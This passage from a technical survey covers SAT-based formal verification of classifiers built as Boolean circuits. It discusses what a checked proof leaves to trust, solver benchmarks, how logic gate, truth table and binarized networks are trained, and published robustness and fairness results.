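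### What one still has to trust

A checked proof establishes that one particular CNF formula is unsatisfiable. To conclude that the classifier on the device has the property, an engineer must also trust several other things:

- The translation from the model to the formula. If the program that writes the clauses leaves out a gate or swaps two inputs, the proof may be flawless and concern a different circuit. Philipp found a solver, Sundance, that ignored commands withdrawing earlier assumptions, and then produced a valid proof for the wrong problem.
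- The property, including its precondition. No checker can tell whether the formula expresses what the engineer meant.
- The checker, including its compiler and the code that reads the files and prints the result. In an early version of Philipp's checker, swapping two exit commands made it print "verified" for every proof it rejected, and the verification tool did not object, because the correctness proof did not yet cover the printing.
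- The hardware and the operating system, both where the checker runs and where the classifier runs. The circuit's proof would not have detected a Pentium that divides wrongly.

Some proofs also contain steps that the checker accepts without justification. The proofs in *Orthogonal Latin Squares of Order Ten with Two Relations* (2025) mark some clauses as "trusted", because another program added them during the search and the solver had no derivation for them.

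One can also prove the translation correct. *Composing SAT and Algebraic Certificates in Lean for End-to-End Circuit Verification* (Kaufmann and Saccomani, 2026) did this for 192 multiplier circuits with 64-bit inputs, using algebra for most of each proof and SAT for one step. Lean reads the original circuit file, constructs the CNF itself, and accepts an UNSAT proof only for that CNF. It checked each complete theorem in under seven minutes. One still has to trust Lean's small proof-checking core, its compiler, and the statement of the theorem, including the list of which input wires belong to which number.

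For an UNSAT verdict to be correct, the translation only has to ensure that every real counterexample gives a satisfying assignment. If the translation also allows assignments that the circuit could never produce, the solver may return a false counterexample, but running the circuit once on the returned input exposes it.

### How strong solvers are now

The SAT Competition is the best regular measure of solver performance. In 2025 the main track gave each solver 5,000 seconds for each of 400 formulas. *The Results of SAT Competition 2025* (Codel, Fazekas and colleagues, 2025) lists AE-Kissat-MAB as the winner with 327 solved, ahead of Kissat-public with 321. CaDiCaL solved the most unsatisfiable formulas, 161. A formula counted as unsolved if the checker could not finish checking its proof within 45,000 seconds. Codel and colleagues estimate that checking a proof takes roughly as long as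 solving the formula, but that LRAT proofs are much faster to check.

*Our FLoC 2026* (SAtRes, 2026), by a research group that took part, gives the main results of the 2026 competition. The winner of the main track, satsuma-iter+kissat, solved 276 formulas within 5,000 seconds each. The competition uses new formulas every year, so this count does not mean that solvers got worse. The group's entry, mallob-quick, won the parallel track by solving 300 formulas on 32 cores within 1,000 seconds each. On 800 cores, it solved 301 within 200 seconds each.

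The 800-core runs solved only one more formula than the 32-core runs, although they gave quicker answers and could use up to five times as much processor time per formula. An engineer whose circuit is too hard for 32 cores therefore probably shouldn't count on a larger cluster. Another variant of the group's solver, which checked its proofs in real time, did significantly worse. It also ran CaDiCaL instead of Kissat, so the checking may not explain the whole difference.

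### Solvers written for one kind of formula

These competition solvers accept any formula. In *The Case for Automated Hyperspecialization*, Green, Le Goues and Brown (2026) tested whether a coding agent could do better by writing a separate solver for each family of formulas. They took 189 families from a public collection, each a set of formulas with a common origin, such as one circuit-checking task. For each family, they gave an agent running GPT-5.6 Sol 80 percent of the formulas to work with and tested its solvers on the rest. A run took an hour and a half and cost $37 on average.

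For each family, the specialists were compared with the best of the last four competition winners. They were faster on 121 of the 189 families and, on average across all 189, 12 times as fast (by a score that also penalizes unsolved formulas). With checking time included, they were 5 times as fast. Many specialists recover the original problem from the clauses. One recognizes formulas about placing rooks on a chessboard and proves that there are more rooks than the rows can hold. About 39 percent of the specialists reconstruct logic gates or whole circuits.

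All of the specialists have to produce a proof for every UNSAT answer. The agents wrote one set of solvers for each of three proof formats: DRAT, the more general DPR, and VeriPB, which allows arithmetic on counts. Each proof goes through a program that fills in details and then a formally verified checker, so nobody has to trust solver code that an AI wrote in two hours. This process caught a bug in one solver, which lost a minus sign whenever it fell on the boundary of a 64-kilobyte buffer, turning a negative literal into a positive one. The checkers also rejected six correct answers because of a bug in the program that fills in details. A bug in that program can cause a valid proof to be rejected, but the verified checker runs afterward and still has to accept the result.

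A specialist solver can find an answer quickly but write a proof that takes a long time to check. On one family of problems, the specialist was 917 times as fast as the best competition winner at solving, but more than three times slower once proof checking was included. A specialist can also do badly on a kind of formula that the agent did not see during development. For one family of graph-coloring problems, the test set included such a formula, with its variables renamed and its clauses reordered, and the specialist did 10,000 times worse than the general solvers.

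Green and colleagues also tried specialists on real circuit comparisons of the kind a miter expresses. On 292 pairs of circuits from the open-source security chip OpenTitan, the specialist was 1.6 times as fast as the standard tool, and still slightly faster with proof checking, which the standard tool does not do. But the agent had received its formulas from these same circuits. The specialist could not handle eight of 16 new pairs, while the standard tool finished all 16. When checking C programs, the specialist was slower than the standard tool on new examples, even without proof checking.

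The researchers assembled a general-purpose solver from more than a hundred early specialists, and it won the "SAT track" of the 2026 competition. In the 2025 results, "SAT track" means the ranking on satisfiable formulas, where a satisfying assignment is all the evidence needed. A different solver, satsuma-iter+kissat, won overall in 2026.

A specialist solver is worth writing only if there are enough similar formulas to solve. In the researchers' simulations, writing one was the best choice for most formula families once there were more than 2,000 formulas. A developer who retrains a circuit classifier and repeats the same robustness checks could plausibly reach that number, and the formulas would be similar because every check would use the same encoding with different gates.

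## How classifiers are trained as Boolean circuits

Ordinary neural networks learn by gradient descent. The training program calculates how slightly increasing each number in the network would change the error, then adjusts every number slightly to reduce the error. This does not work directly on a circuit, because no gate lies partway between an AND and an OR. Trying every combination of gates is also infeasible, since even a 900-gate circuit with 16 possible gates in each position has about $10^{1084}$ versions.

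In *Deep Differentiable Logic Gate Networks*, Petersen, Kuehne and colleagues (2022) got around this by training a differentiable approximation of the circuit, then replacing it with discrete logic gates after training. This produces a logic gate network, the kind of classifier that Kresse and colleagues checked.

### Sixteen gates in one position

Before training, the program randomly picks two inputs for each gate from the previous layer, and these connections never change. Training only decides which gate goes in each position. Two bits have four combinations, and a gate can output 0 or 1 for each, so there are $2^4 = 16$ possible gates. These include AND, OR, XOR and their negations, gates that pass on one input and ignore the other, one gate that always outputs 0, and one that always outputs 1.

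During training, signals can take any value from 0 to 1, and every gate has a real-valued version:

| Gate | Real-valued version |
|---|---|
| a AND b | $ab$ |
| a OR b | $a + b - ab$ |
| a XOR b | $a + b - 2ab$ |
| NOT a | $1 - a$ |
| a (passed on) | $a$ |

If *a* and *b* are the probabilities that two independent bits are 1, each formula gives the probability that the gate outputs 1. The bits in a real network are often not independent. For example, "a AND NOT a" is always 0, but the formulas give $a(1-a)$, which is 0.25 when *a* is 0.5. This error doesn't affect the finished circuit, because its bits are all 0 or 1, and for those values the formulas match the truth tables exactly.

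Each position has 16 adjustable weights $w_1, \dots, w_{16}$, one per gate. A function called softmax turns them into positive shares that add up to 1, and the position outputs the weighted average of all 16 gates $g_i$:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{w_i}}{\sum_j e^{w_j}}, \qquad \text{output} = \sum_{i=1}^{16} p_i \, g_i(a,b).$$

This average changes smoothly with the weights, so gradient descent can train them. After training, the program keeps the gate with the largest share in each position and discards the other 15.

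In training, the program sums the values in each class's block of outputs, divides the sums by a constant called the temperature, and applies another softmax to get class probabilities. In the finished circuit, the sums are the popcounts, and the division no longer matters because it cannot change which class wins. But the temperature has a large effect on training. In *From MNIST to ImageNet*, Brändle, Aczel and colleagues (2025) trained the same network at several temperatures on MNIST, a standard set of 70,000 handwritten digits. Accuracy was 92.2% at a temperature of 1 and 98.3% at 30.

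### Training one gate

Suppose one position should become an AND, and all its weights start at 0. Every gate then has a share of 1/16. For any input, exactly eight of the 16 gates output 1, so the position always outputs 0.5.

The derivative of the output with respect to $w_i$ is $p_i(g_i(a,b) - \text{output})$. If the output should be higher, a training step therefore raises the weights of the gates that output 1 on this input and lowers the others. One step on the squared error over all four inputs adds a fixed amount to a gate's weight for each input the gate gets right and subtracts the same amount for each input it gets wrong.

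| Gates | Inputs right | New weight | New share of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 4 | 1 | 15.0% |
| a, b, XNOR, always 0 | 3 | 0.5 | 9.1% |
| six others, including OR | 2 | 0 | 5.5% |
| four others, including XOR | 1 | −0.5 | 3.3% |
| NAND | 0 | −1 | 2.0% |

The step size here is much larger than a real one, to make the weights round numbers. The output on input 11 rises from 0.5 to 0.62, and the output on the other three inputs falls to 0.38. In a real network, individual gates have no targets. The error in the class scores, traced back through the later layers, only indicates whether a gate's output should rise or fall.

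If training brings the weight of AND to 5 with the rest at 0, AND has a share of 91 percent. The position outputs 0.95 on input 11 and 0.05 on every other input. Keeping only AND changes these values slightly, to 1 and 0.

### The discretization gap

The correction can be large. Suppose a position ends training with a 55 percent share for AND and 45 percent for "pass on a". When a = 1 and b = 0, it outputs 0.45. In the finished circuit it becomes an AND and outputs 0, though the later layers were trained with 0.45. Many such changes can add up to wrong answers. The discretization gap is the difference in accuracy between the smooth network and the finished circuit.

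Petersen and colleagues measured a gap below 0.1 percentage points on MNIST in 2022. The gap can be much larger on CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 small color photographs in ten classes such as cats and trucks. *Mind the Gap* (Yousefi, Plesner and colleagues, 2025) reports a gap of up to 3 points that grew with depth. In the paper's 12-layer network, half of the positions still had shares about as evenly spread as before training.

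To fix this, they add fresh random noise to the 16 weights at every training step and use only the gate with the highest total, so later layers always receive real bits. If the noise comes from a Gumbel distribution, each gate is chosen with probability equal to its share. The undecided position above would be an AND 55 percent of the time and would pass on *a* 45 percent of the time. The program still uses the smooth average to calculate the changes to the weights, a trick called a straight-through estimator.

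The noise also favors solutions that tolerate small changes to the weights. Yousefi and colleagues showed that, for a noise temperature $\tau$, it adds approximately

$$\frac{\pi^2}{12\tau^2} \times (\text{curvature of the error})$$

to the error that training minimizes. Where the curvature is low, rounding each position to a single gate should do less damage. On CIFAR-10 the method cut the gap by 98 percent, left no position undecided, and reached the same accuracy 4.5 times sooner. The noise reduced the gap even without the straight-through estimator, but the two together reduced it further.

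An, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *On the Depth Scalability of Logic Gate Networks*, drop the noise and always use the gate with the largest share when computing outputs. The network therefore runs as a Boolean circuit throughout training, so there is no gap between the trained network and the final circuit.

The gap between the smooth network and the finished circuit does not invalidate a proof, because the solver checks the circuit itself. The gap does affect how useful the circuit is, which the developer can measure by testing the circuit rather than the network.

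### Making the circuits deeper and wider

The networks of 2022 worked well only up to about six layers. With random starting weights, every position outputs something close to 0.5, and the training signal fades as it passes back through the layers. In *Convolutional Differentiable Logic Gate Networks*, Petersen, Kuehne and colleagues (2024) instead start each position with a share of about 90% for "pass on a". Information then travels through the untrained network almost unchanged, and training replaces a pass-through gate only where another gate helps. In one of their CIFAR-10 networks, using random starting weights instead reduced accuracy from 85.0% to 76.2%.

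They also borrowed convolution from image recognition, where a network applies the same small detector at every position in the image. Their detectors are small trees of gates. In a tree of depth two, for example, four nearby bits enter two gates, and a third gate combines the results. This lets the circuit use the relationships between neighboring pixels, which random wiring across the whole image cannot exploit.

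These starting weights alone do not make depth useful. An and colleagues trained randomly wired networks with 12,000 gates per layer on CIFAR-10, using both the pass-through start and the straight-through estimator. Accuracy fell from 50.6% with 4 layers to 47.9% with 150. They attribute the drop to the random wiring, because after a few layers an early gate influences nearly every output, and the training signals from those outputs fade or cancel each other.

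An and colleagues' alternative gives each gate one input from the gate in the same position in the previous layer and one directly from the original image. Training chooses the second input from 32 random candidates. *LILogic Net* (2025) also tested learned wiring with 32 candidates, as a compromise between accuracy and training time. With An and colleagues' wiring, accuracy rose from 53.6% with 4 layers to 56.5% with 150.

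In a 100-layer network of this kind, 88 percent of the 1.2 million gates passed on a value from the previous layer unchanged, and only about 140,000 combined two inputs. Pass-through gates are trivial to remove, so the circuit a solver has to handle can have far fewer gates than a training paper reports. The wiring is also much simpler than "100 layers" suggests, because each output bit is the end of a single chain of gates that takes in one image bit at a time.

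In *Overcoming Kernel Redundancy for Scaling Logic Gate Networks*, Park, Lee and colleagues (2026) widened convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 and found that accuracy leveled off because the additional trees resembled the existing ones. They compared trees gate by gate, counting the truth table rows on which the gates differ. The average difference between two trees fell from 3.05 with 128 trees in the first layer to 1.86 with 512. They then added a small circuit that uses the input to select one of several groups of trees, which kept the trees different and improved accuracy. The selector is made of gates, with a popcount to choose the group, so the whole network remains a circuit, but a solver would presumably have to account for every possible selection.

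### Truth table networks

One can also train something closer to an ordinary neural network, as long as it is built from pieces small enough to tabulate. A piece with *n* input bits has only $2^n$ possible inputs, so a program can run it on all of them and record the results, however complicated its arithmetic. *LogicNets* (2020) used this to put neurons on reprogrammable chips, whose basic components are small truth tables.

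*Truth Table Net* (Benamira, Peyrin and colleagues, 2024) builds image classifiers from blocks with at most 16 input bits. Each block has two small layers with real-valued weights, and a step function turns the block's result into one bit. Training uses gradient descent, again with a straight-through estimator for the step functions. After training, the program runs each block on all of its possible inputs (at most 65,536), which takes less than a millisecond, and converts the resulting truth table into clauses. For blocks with up to 12 input bits, it can find the shortest possible set of clauses.

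The worked example is a block with four input bits and 20 weights, such as 10, −5 and 9. On input 0001, the weighted sums come to −15 + 16 = 1, which is positive, so the block outputs 1. On the other 15 inputs, the total is zero or negative, so it outputs 0. The block's 20 weights therefore implement a single Boolean rule, which outputs 1 only when the last bit is on and the other three are off.

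Limiting block size lowers accuracy. On CIFAR-10, accuracy was 77.5% with 4 input bits per block, 86.0% with 16, and 89.1% with 24, but a 24-bit table has almost 17 million rows. These networks also begin with a layer of floating-point arithmetic that the tables don't include, so a proof about the tables alone would start from the bits this layer produces, not from the image.

The blocks are one kind of lookup table, and the entries of such tables can also be trained directly. A two-input gate is a table with four entries, so this extends the method of Petersen and colleagues to more inputs. *TT-Sparse* (2026) also learns which few inputs each table takes. Its tables can represent only functions that a single weighted sum and threshold can compute, which excludes XOR, but this restriction made little practical difference on tabular data.

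### Binarized networks

Neurons in a binarized neural network are ordinary neurons whose weights and activations can only be +1 or −1. The product of an input and its weight is +1 if they match and −1 otherwise, so *m* matches among *n* inputs give a sum of $m - (n - m) = 2m - n$, which is at least zero exactly when half or more match. A circuit can compute this with a row of XNOR gates, a popcount and a comparison. For example, writing −1 as 0, inputs 10110 and weights 11100 match in three places out of five, so the sum is 1 and the neuron outputs 1.

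During training, the program stores a real-valued version of each weight and uses only its sign to compute outputs. Small updates can accumulate in the stored value until the sign flips. Developers can therefore use many of the standard methods for training neural networks, which is an advantage over training gates directly.

The drawback is the size of the circuit. Petersen and colleagues estimated in 2024 that each multiplication and addition in such a network takes about eight gates, so a neuron with 1,000 inputs needs roughly 8,000. They also noted that many networks described as binarized use full-precision numbers in places. Only a network that is binary throughout has the compact Boolean form described here.

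### Accuracy and circuit size

The table gives the gate count and test accuracy for some of these circuits. The 2022 and 2024 figures show where the field started.

| Data | Kind of circuit | Source | Gates | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | random wiring | Petersen and colleagues, 2022 | 48,000 | 97.7% |
| MNIST | truth tables | Benamira and colleagues, 2024 | 188,000, plus 2.9 million in the last layer | 98.3% |
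| MNIST | convolutional | Petersen and colleagues, 2024 | 1.27 million | 99.35% |
| MNIST | inputs at every layer | An and colleagues, 2026 | 48,000 | 98.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | random wiring | Petersen and colleagues, 2022 | 5.12 million | 62.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | truth tables | Benamira and colleagues, 2024 | 189 million | 70.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | convolutional | Petersen and colleagues, 2024 | 61 million | 86.3% |
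| CIFAR-10 | inputs at every layer | An and colleagues, 2026 | 10.2 million | 59.6% |

A binarized network with the same 86.3% accuracy on CIFAR-10 as the convolutional circuit needed 1.78 billion gates. An and colleagues' CIFAR-10 result is below the one from 2024, probably because they did not use convolution or artificially varied training images. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, their best network reached 30.6% accuracy, also with 10.2 million gates.

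Even the smallest MNIST circuits in the table have about 50 times as many gates as the largest circuit that Kresse and colleagues checked. Raising MNIST accuracy from 98.2% to 99.35% increases the gate count by a further factor of over 20.

Brändle and colleagues found that circuits were at least as accurate as ordinary networks on three datasets. They trained circuits of six layers with 64,000 gates each and ordinary networks with three hidden layers on the same data, and tested both on inputs given as bits. On MNIST, the circuits reached 98.3% accuracy at the best temperature, and the best ordinary network reached 97.4%. On CIFAR-10 the figures were 54.7% and 49.9%, and on CIFAR-100 they were 22.9% and 22.8%.

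Fully connected networks like these are a weak baseline, though. Ordinary convolutional networks passed 95 percent accuracy on CIFAR-10 years ago, well above any circuit in the table.

Part of the accuracy loss comes from turning images into bits. In tests by Brändle and colleagues on Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of small grayscale images of clothing, an ordinary network scored 88.8% on the original images and 78.6% when every pixel was reduced to black or white. The network had been trained on grayscale pixels, so some of the drop may come from the unfamiliar format.

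The circuits fell behind the ordinary network on ImageNet-32, a collection of 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 classes, shrunk to 32 by 32 pixels. With 256,000 gates per layer, they came close to it only for up to 100 classes, and doubling the width barely helped. Brändle and colleagues suggest that this is because each output bit depends on so little of the image. Each gate has two inputs, so after six layers an output bit can depend on at most $2^6 = 64$ of the 9,216 input bits, or 0.7 percent. On artificial data, where fixed bits identify each class, circuits beat the ordinary network even with 2,000 classes. The popcount layer can therefore handle many classes, and the difficulty more likely lies in extracting useful features from photographs.

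On full ImageNet, Benamira and colleagues reached 41.6% accuracy with truth table blocks, close to the 44.2% of an early binarized network. They report that later binarized networks reach 70 to 75%. Their ImageNet model has a floating-point first layer, so it is not made only of small truth tables.

### Exact conversion and distillation

It would be convenient to convert an existing trained network into a circuit and verify the circuit. The conversion method determines whether a proof about the circuit also applies to the network.

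Tabulating a truth table block is exact because the table matches the block on every input. A network made entirely of such blocks therefore gives the same outputs as its circuit. Writing a fully binary network as gates is also exact. In both cases, a counterexample or proof for the circuit also holds for the network, and vice versa.

Some methods that extract circuits from networks give no such guarantee. *How to Turn an Attention Neural Network into an Interpretable Hard-Logic Predicate* (2026) runs a network on its training data and records which combinations of features occur. It fits truth tables to these combinations and leaves the other rows unspecified, so the simplification step can fill them with whatever values give the smallest circuit. The circuit and the network may therefore disagree on unfamiliar inputs, where a proof is most needed.

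Distillation is a still looser method, in which a second model, the student, learns to match the class probabilities that a trained network, the teacher, gives for the training examples, along with the correct labels. Suh and Jha (2026), in *Knowledge Distillation from Neural Networks to Differentiable Logic Networks*, trained circuit students this way on 20 tabular datasets, learning both the wiring and the gates. They tried four variants and averaged accuracy over the classes so that rare classes counted equally.

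The best result was on a liver disease dataset, where a circuit trained without a teacher reached 59.4% accuracy, a distilled circuit reached 74.9% and the teacher reached 79.3%. Of the four distillation variants, the one with the best average rank beat ordinary training on 11 datasets, tied on 2 and did worse on 7. Choosing the best variant for each dataset therefore makes distillation look more reliable than it is. Most of the student circuits had a few thousand gates, while the teachers would need millions.

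Suh and Jha report how accurate teachers and students are, but not how often they agree. The accuracies do set a minimum for disagreement. On a letter recognition dataset, the teacher scored 97.0% and the best student 75.5%, so they must disagree on at least 21.5% of the test cases, with each class weighted equally. On a heart disease dataset, the student scored 86.6% and its teacher 83.8%, so that student cannot have been an exact copy either. Equal accuracy would not prove that two models agree, since two models that are each right 90% of the time can still disagree on up to 20% of cases.

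A proof that the student treats two similar patients alike therefore does not apply to the teacher, so a developer who wants the guarantee has to deploy the student.

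## What has been proved about trained circuits

Researchers have run exact checks on logic gate networks, truth table networks and binarized networks. They have proved statements about every possible loan applicant for circuits of a few hundred gates, but mostly about one picture at a time for larger image classifiers.

### Fairness in 150 small circuits

Kresse and colleagues trained logic gate networks on five datasets of personal records to predict credit risk (German Credit), income (Adult and Adult-5), bar exam success (Law School) and the risk of reoffending (COMPAS).

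| Dataset | Records | Features (of which numeric) | Classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 1,000 | 16 (4) | 2 |
| Adult | 46,033 | 7 (3) | 2 |
| Law School | 21,982 | 9 (4) | 2 |
| COMPAS | 60,798 | 8 (1) | 3 |
| Adult-5 | 195,665 | 7 (3) | 5 |

The 150 circuits cover six sizes, from 50 to 300 gates in each of the three layers, with five random starts per size on each of five datasets. Even the smallest circuits were about as accurate as the ordinary networks that Athavale and colleagues had checked, except on COMPAS, where circuits needed more than 100 gates per layer to match those networks.

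For fairness, the confidence-based global property from before applies to pairs of people who differ only in a sensitive attribute such as gender. If *s* is the sensitive attribute and *r* is the rest of the record, the property is

$$\text{for every } r \text{ and } s \neq s':\quad \mathrm{conf}(s,r) > \kappa \;\Rightarrow\; f(s,r) = f(s',r).$$

Raising the confidence threshold *κ* only removes pairs from consideration, so if the property holds at one threshold, it holds at every higher one. A binary search can therefore find the lowest safe threshold to within 0.05, which takes four or five solver runs. If the search ends at 0.80, changing a person's gender would not change any prediction made with confidence above 0.80. The solver will normally also have found a pair that breaks the property at a threshold at most 0.05 lower.

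For gender, the solver Kissat finished within its eight-hour limit on 131 of the 150 circuits. The 19 it did not finish were all among the 20 German Credit circuits with 150 or more gates per layer.

Many checks finished well within the time limit. Kresse and colleagues also tested individual thresholds on one of the largest COMPAS circuits, with 900 gates, and one of the smallest German Credit circuits, with 150. Every query took less than ten seconds, and the slowest were near the boundary between fair and unfair thresholds. The German Credit circuit was fair with respect to age at every threshold, so changing a person's age never changes its prediction.

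Having the fewest records doesn't make German Credit easier to check, because the solver searches over possible people, not the records. Kresse and colleagues suggest that the size of the encoded input matters, especially the number of numeric features. They also found that circuits with more classes were generally faster to check. With 300 output bits, two classes get 150 bits each and five classes get 60 each, so five classes leave fewer possible confidence values to distinguish. They call for further work on both explanations.

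Larger circuits were not necessarily less fair. For ethnicity, the lowest safe threshold stayed about the same or fell as the circuits grew, but this did not hold for gender on every dataset.

### The output layer costs the most

In the main experiment all three layers grew together, so it could not show which layer made the checks slow. Kresse and colleagues therefore trained more Adult circuits in two series, one with the output layer fixed at 150 gates while the two earlier layers grew, and one with the earlier layers fixed at 150 gates while the output layer grew.

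Enlarging the earlier layers increased solving time only slightly, but enlarging the output layer increased it substantially. A circuit with layers of 300, 300 and 150 gates (750 in total) was therefore easier to check than one with layers of 150, 150 and 300 (600 in total). This is probably because the formula has to encode sorting and comparing all the output bits, while an extra gate in an earlier layer adds only a few clauses.

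The larger output layer also allows finer distinctions in confidence. The highest confidence below 1 is 150/151 (about 0.993) with 150 output bits per class, compared with 75/76 (about 0.987) with 75.

A designer who wants a checkable circuit should probably keep the output layer small and add gates earlier. Accuracy was only modestly lower here with the output layer fixed at 150 gates (82.6%) than with 300 (83.4%).

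### Certified thresholds that no input reaches

Kresse and colleagues also searched for the lowest safe confidence threshold for global robustness, with several tolerances for the numeric features. The search generally took longest with a tolerance of one bucket.

On Adult, with tolerances of four and five buckets, the search returned thresholds for all five tested circuits that no possible input reaches, so the proofs are correct but vacuous. On Adult-5, at least some of the circuits had inputs that reached the threshold.

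A search of this kind always finds a safe threshold, because confidence never exceeds 1 and so every circuit, however erratic, has the property at *κ* = 1. A reader who saw only the certified threshold for a tolerance of five buckets might mistake it for evidence of unusual robustness. Kresse and colleagues avoided this mistake by checking whether any input reaches each threshold. They note that Athavale and colleagues had not done this for ordinary networks.

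Finding one such input shows that the property is not empty, but it still protects almost nobody if only one possible person in a million gets a prediction above the threshold. Reporting the share of real records above the threshold would be more useful, and it requires only running the circuit on the dataset.

The definition makes high thresholds likely, because a pair counts as a violation even if one person gets a prediction with confidence 0.95 and a similar person gets the opposite prediction with confidence 0.51. *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (2026) introduces a symmetric version for ordinary networks that ignores changes leading to a low-confidence prediction. Under that definition, the lowest safe threshold could only fall or stay the same, so fewer of the proofs might be empty. But the guarantee would be weaker, because it would allow a high-confidence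 acceptance to change to a low-confidence refusal.

### Binarized networks, from minutes to milliseconds

Work on binarized networks began several years earlier. Narodytska and colleagues gave the first exact Boolean encoding of a deep neural network and used it to check local robustness on handwritten digits. They trained a network with 500 hidden neurons on each of three datasets: ordinary MNIST (95.7% test accuracy), MNIST with rotated digits (71%), and MNIST with patches of photographs behind the digits (70%).

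The experiment used 200 images from each dataset, all of which the network had classified correctly. Every pixel could change by up to 1, 3 or 5 brightness levels, and the SAT solver had 300 seconds per image. It finished 1,528 of the 1,800 cases, or 85 percent, in an average of 18 to 80 seconds depending on the dataset and tolerance.

When the solver finishes a case, it has either proved the network robust or found a counterexample. For the digits with photographic backgrounds, it finished 191 cases at the smallest tolerance and proved the network robust on 138 of them. At a tolerance of five levels, it finished 104 and proved the network robust on only 3. A high share of finished cases therefore doesn't show that a network is robust, and may mean that it is easy to fool.

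Narodytska and colleagues also tried splitting the formula after the network's first block of neurons. The solver uses one part to find first-block outputs that some allowed image can produce, and the other to test whether those outputs lead to a wrong class. If they don't, it identifies why and excludes all first-block outputs to which the same reason applies. This was faster on average for all three datasets, but it solved slightly fewer cases on ordinary MNIST.

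Cheng and colleagues checked whether any possible image could get a high score for both of two particular classes. Each network had three hidden layers, with 100 neurons per layer in the MNIST network and 500 and 1,000 in the two networks for German traffic signs. With a plain encoding, the solver finished 7 of 13 queries within 90 minutes. It ran out of memory on all four queries about the largest network, even with 250 gigabytes.

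Cheng and colleagues then made the circuits smaller by counting the matches on a group of inputs only once when several neurons in a layer have the same weights on those inputs. With this change the solver finished 12 of the 13 queries, typically in half the time or less. The remaining query was whether an image could score at least 60% for both of two traffic signs. Cheng and colleagues suspect that 60% is close to the point where such images stop existing. Kresse and colleagues' queries were slowest at this kind of boundary.

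Only two of the 12 answers were proofs. One showed that no 784-pixel black-and-white image scores at least 90% for two digits at once. This may reveal little about what the network learned. Each score counts how many of the last hidden layer's 100 bits match that class's weights. A bit can't match two opposite weights, so if the two classes' weights differ in *d* positions, their scores add up to at most 200 − *d* (ignoring a constant bias term). Both can therefore reach 90 only when *d* is at most 20. The weights for two different digits probably differ in more than 20 positions, in which case the property would hold whatever the first three layers compute.

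Jia and Rinard (2020) made the large improvement in *Efficient Exact Verification of Binarized Neural Networks* by changing both the solver and the training. Their solver, MiniSatCS, handles a statement such as "at most *b* of these bits are 1" without first translating it into clauses. It keeps a running count for each neuron. If the neuron's output requires at most *b* ones and *b* bits are already 1, the others must be 0. This made solving more than a hundred times faster than with the unmodified solver.

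The changes to training had an even larger effect. One, called BinMask, learns which connections to remove, and removes them more evenly across layers than the usual method. In a small MNIST network, the usual method removed 81% of all connections but only 16% of those in the first layer, whose weights the network reuses across the image. BinMask removed 84% of all connections and 91% of those in the first layer. Average solving time over 40 images fell from 756 seconds to 0.002 seconds, while accuracy fell from 97.6% to 97.4%.

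That was not enough for a larger network, so they also penalized neurons with high counting limits. The output of a neuron that tests whether more than three bits are 1 can be determined sooner than that of a neuron that tests whether more than 150 are. On MNIST, the average limit fell from 148 to 2.7 and the average solving time from 2,443 seconds to 0.005 seconds, while accuracy on unaltered images fell from 98.9% to 96.3%. On CIFAR-10, at the stronger of the two noise levels tested, the same penalty reduced accuracy much more, from 53.9% to 35.2%.

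Jia and Rinard used these methods to measure verified accuracy, the share of test images that a network classifies correctly and for which no allowed change alters the class. They compared the exact results with those of a standard attack, which uses gradients to search for a harmful change. In one MNIST experiment, the attack failed on 87.9% of test images, but only 77.6% were robust, so the attack missed an existing counterexample for about one image in ten. For a CIFAR-10 network trained with a less suitable gradient method, accuracy under attack was 22.8% and verified accuracy was 11.1%.

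They also checked a pair of networks that rejects an image unless both agree on its class. A changed image fools the pair only if both networks give the same wrong answer. The pair could be fooled on 17.2% of MNIST images, compared with 22.4% for the better network alone. Each query took 0.003 seconds on average, even with two networks and a more complicated condition.

*An SMT-Based Approach for Verifying Binarized Neural Networks* (Amir, Wu and colleagues, 2020) extends a verifier for ordinary neural networks to networks that are only partly binarized. The method combines case splits on the binary neurons with linear equations over real numbers, so it does not need to turn the whole network into a circuit.

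### Truth table networks against a general verifier

Benamira and colleagues report that verifying local robustness on one image takes about 10 milliseconds for their truth table networks and about 100 seconds for ordinary networks with a leading verifier. The truth table networks they verified had tables with nine input bits and lacked the floating-point first layer that some of their more accurate models use.

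The general verifier was α,β-CROWN, a winner of the annual competition for neural network verification. Averaged over seven benchmarks from the competition, it took 96 seconds per MNIST image and timed out on 13 percent of cases. For CIFAR-10, it took 175 seconds per image and timed out on 27 percent. The truth table networks averaged 0.06 seconds for MNIST and 0.14 for CIFAR-10, making them 1,600 and 1,250 times as fast, and never timed out. The headline figures imply a factor of 10,000, but only by using the fastest truth table result, 0.012 seconds for MNIST with weak noise. Benamira and colleagues also estimate that 1,000 CIFAR-10 images would take 14 seconds instead of two days, but at 0.14 seconds each they would take 140 seconds.

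The larger problem is that the two tools verified different networks. The competition tests verifiers on networks that other people designed, whereas Benamira and colleagues designed their own network to be easy to verify. They acknowledge that the results are not directly comparable. A developer who already has an ordinary network can't get the speedup just by switching verifiers and would have to train and deploy a different model.

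It is fairer to compare the truth table networks with other networks trained for easy verification, on both verified accuracy and time. Jia and Rinard list results for ordinary networks that Xiao and colleagues trained this way, and the table combines these with the results for binarized and truth table networks. Each cell gives verified accuracy and average time per image. Pixel values run from 0 to 1, so a tolerance of 0.1 lets every pixel change by up to a tenth of the brightness range.

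| Data and tolerance | Ordinary (small) | Binarized (small) | Binarized (large) | Truth table |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 94.3%, 5.5 s | 89.3%, 0.016 s | 91.7%, 0.11 s | 95.1%, 0.012 s |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 80.7%, 7.1 s | 66.4%, 0.015 s | 77.6%, 0.12 s | 66.2%, 0.065 s |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 45.9%, 66 s | 26.1%, 0.027 s | 30.5%, 0.18 s | 32.3%, 0.06 s |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 20.3%, 61 s | 18.9%, 0.033 s | 22.6%, 0.18 s | 21.1%, 0.04 s |

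On MNIST with weak noise, the truth table network is at least as good as the ordinary one and about 450 times as fast to check. On CIFAR-10 with weak noise it is about 1,100 times as fast, but its verified accuracy is almost 14 points lower. With strong noise on CIFAR-10, all four kinds of network are robust on only about a fifth of the images, and the truth table network classifies just 31% of unaltered images correctly. So the speedup is real, and on easy images it costs little or nothing. On photographs, it can cost a lot of accuracy. (The experiments used different machines, and the ordinary networks' times come from an older verifier, so the exact ratios mean little.)

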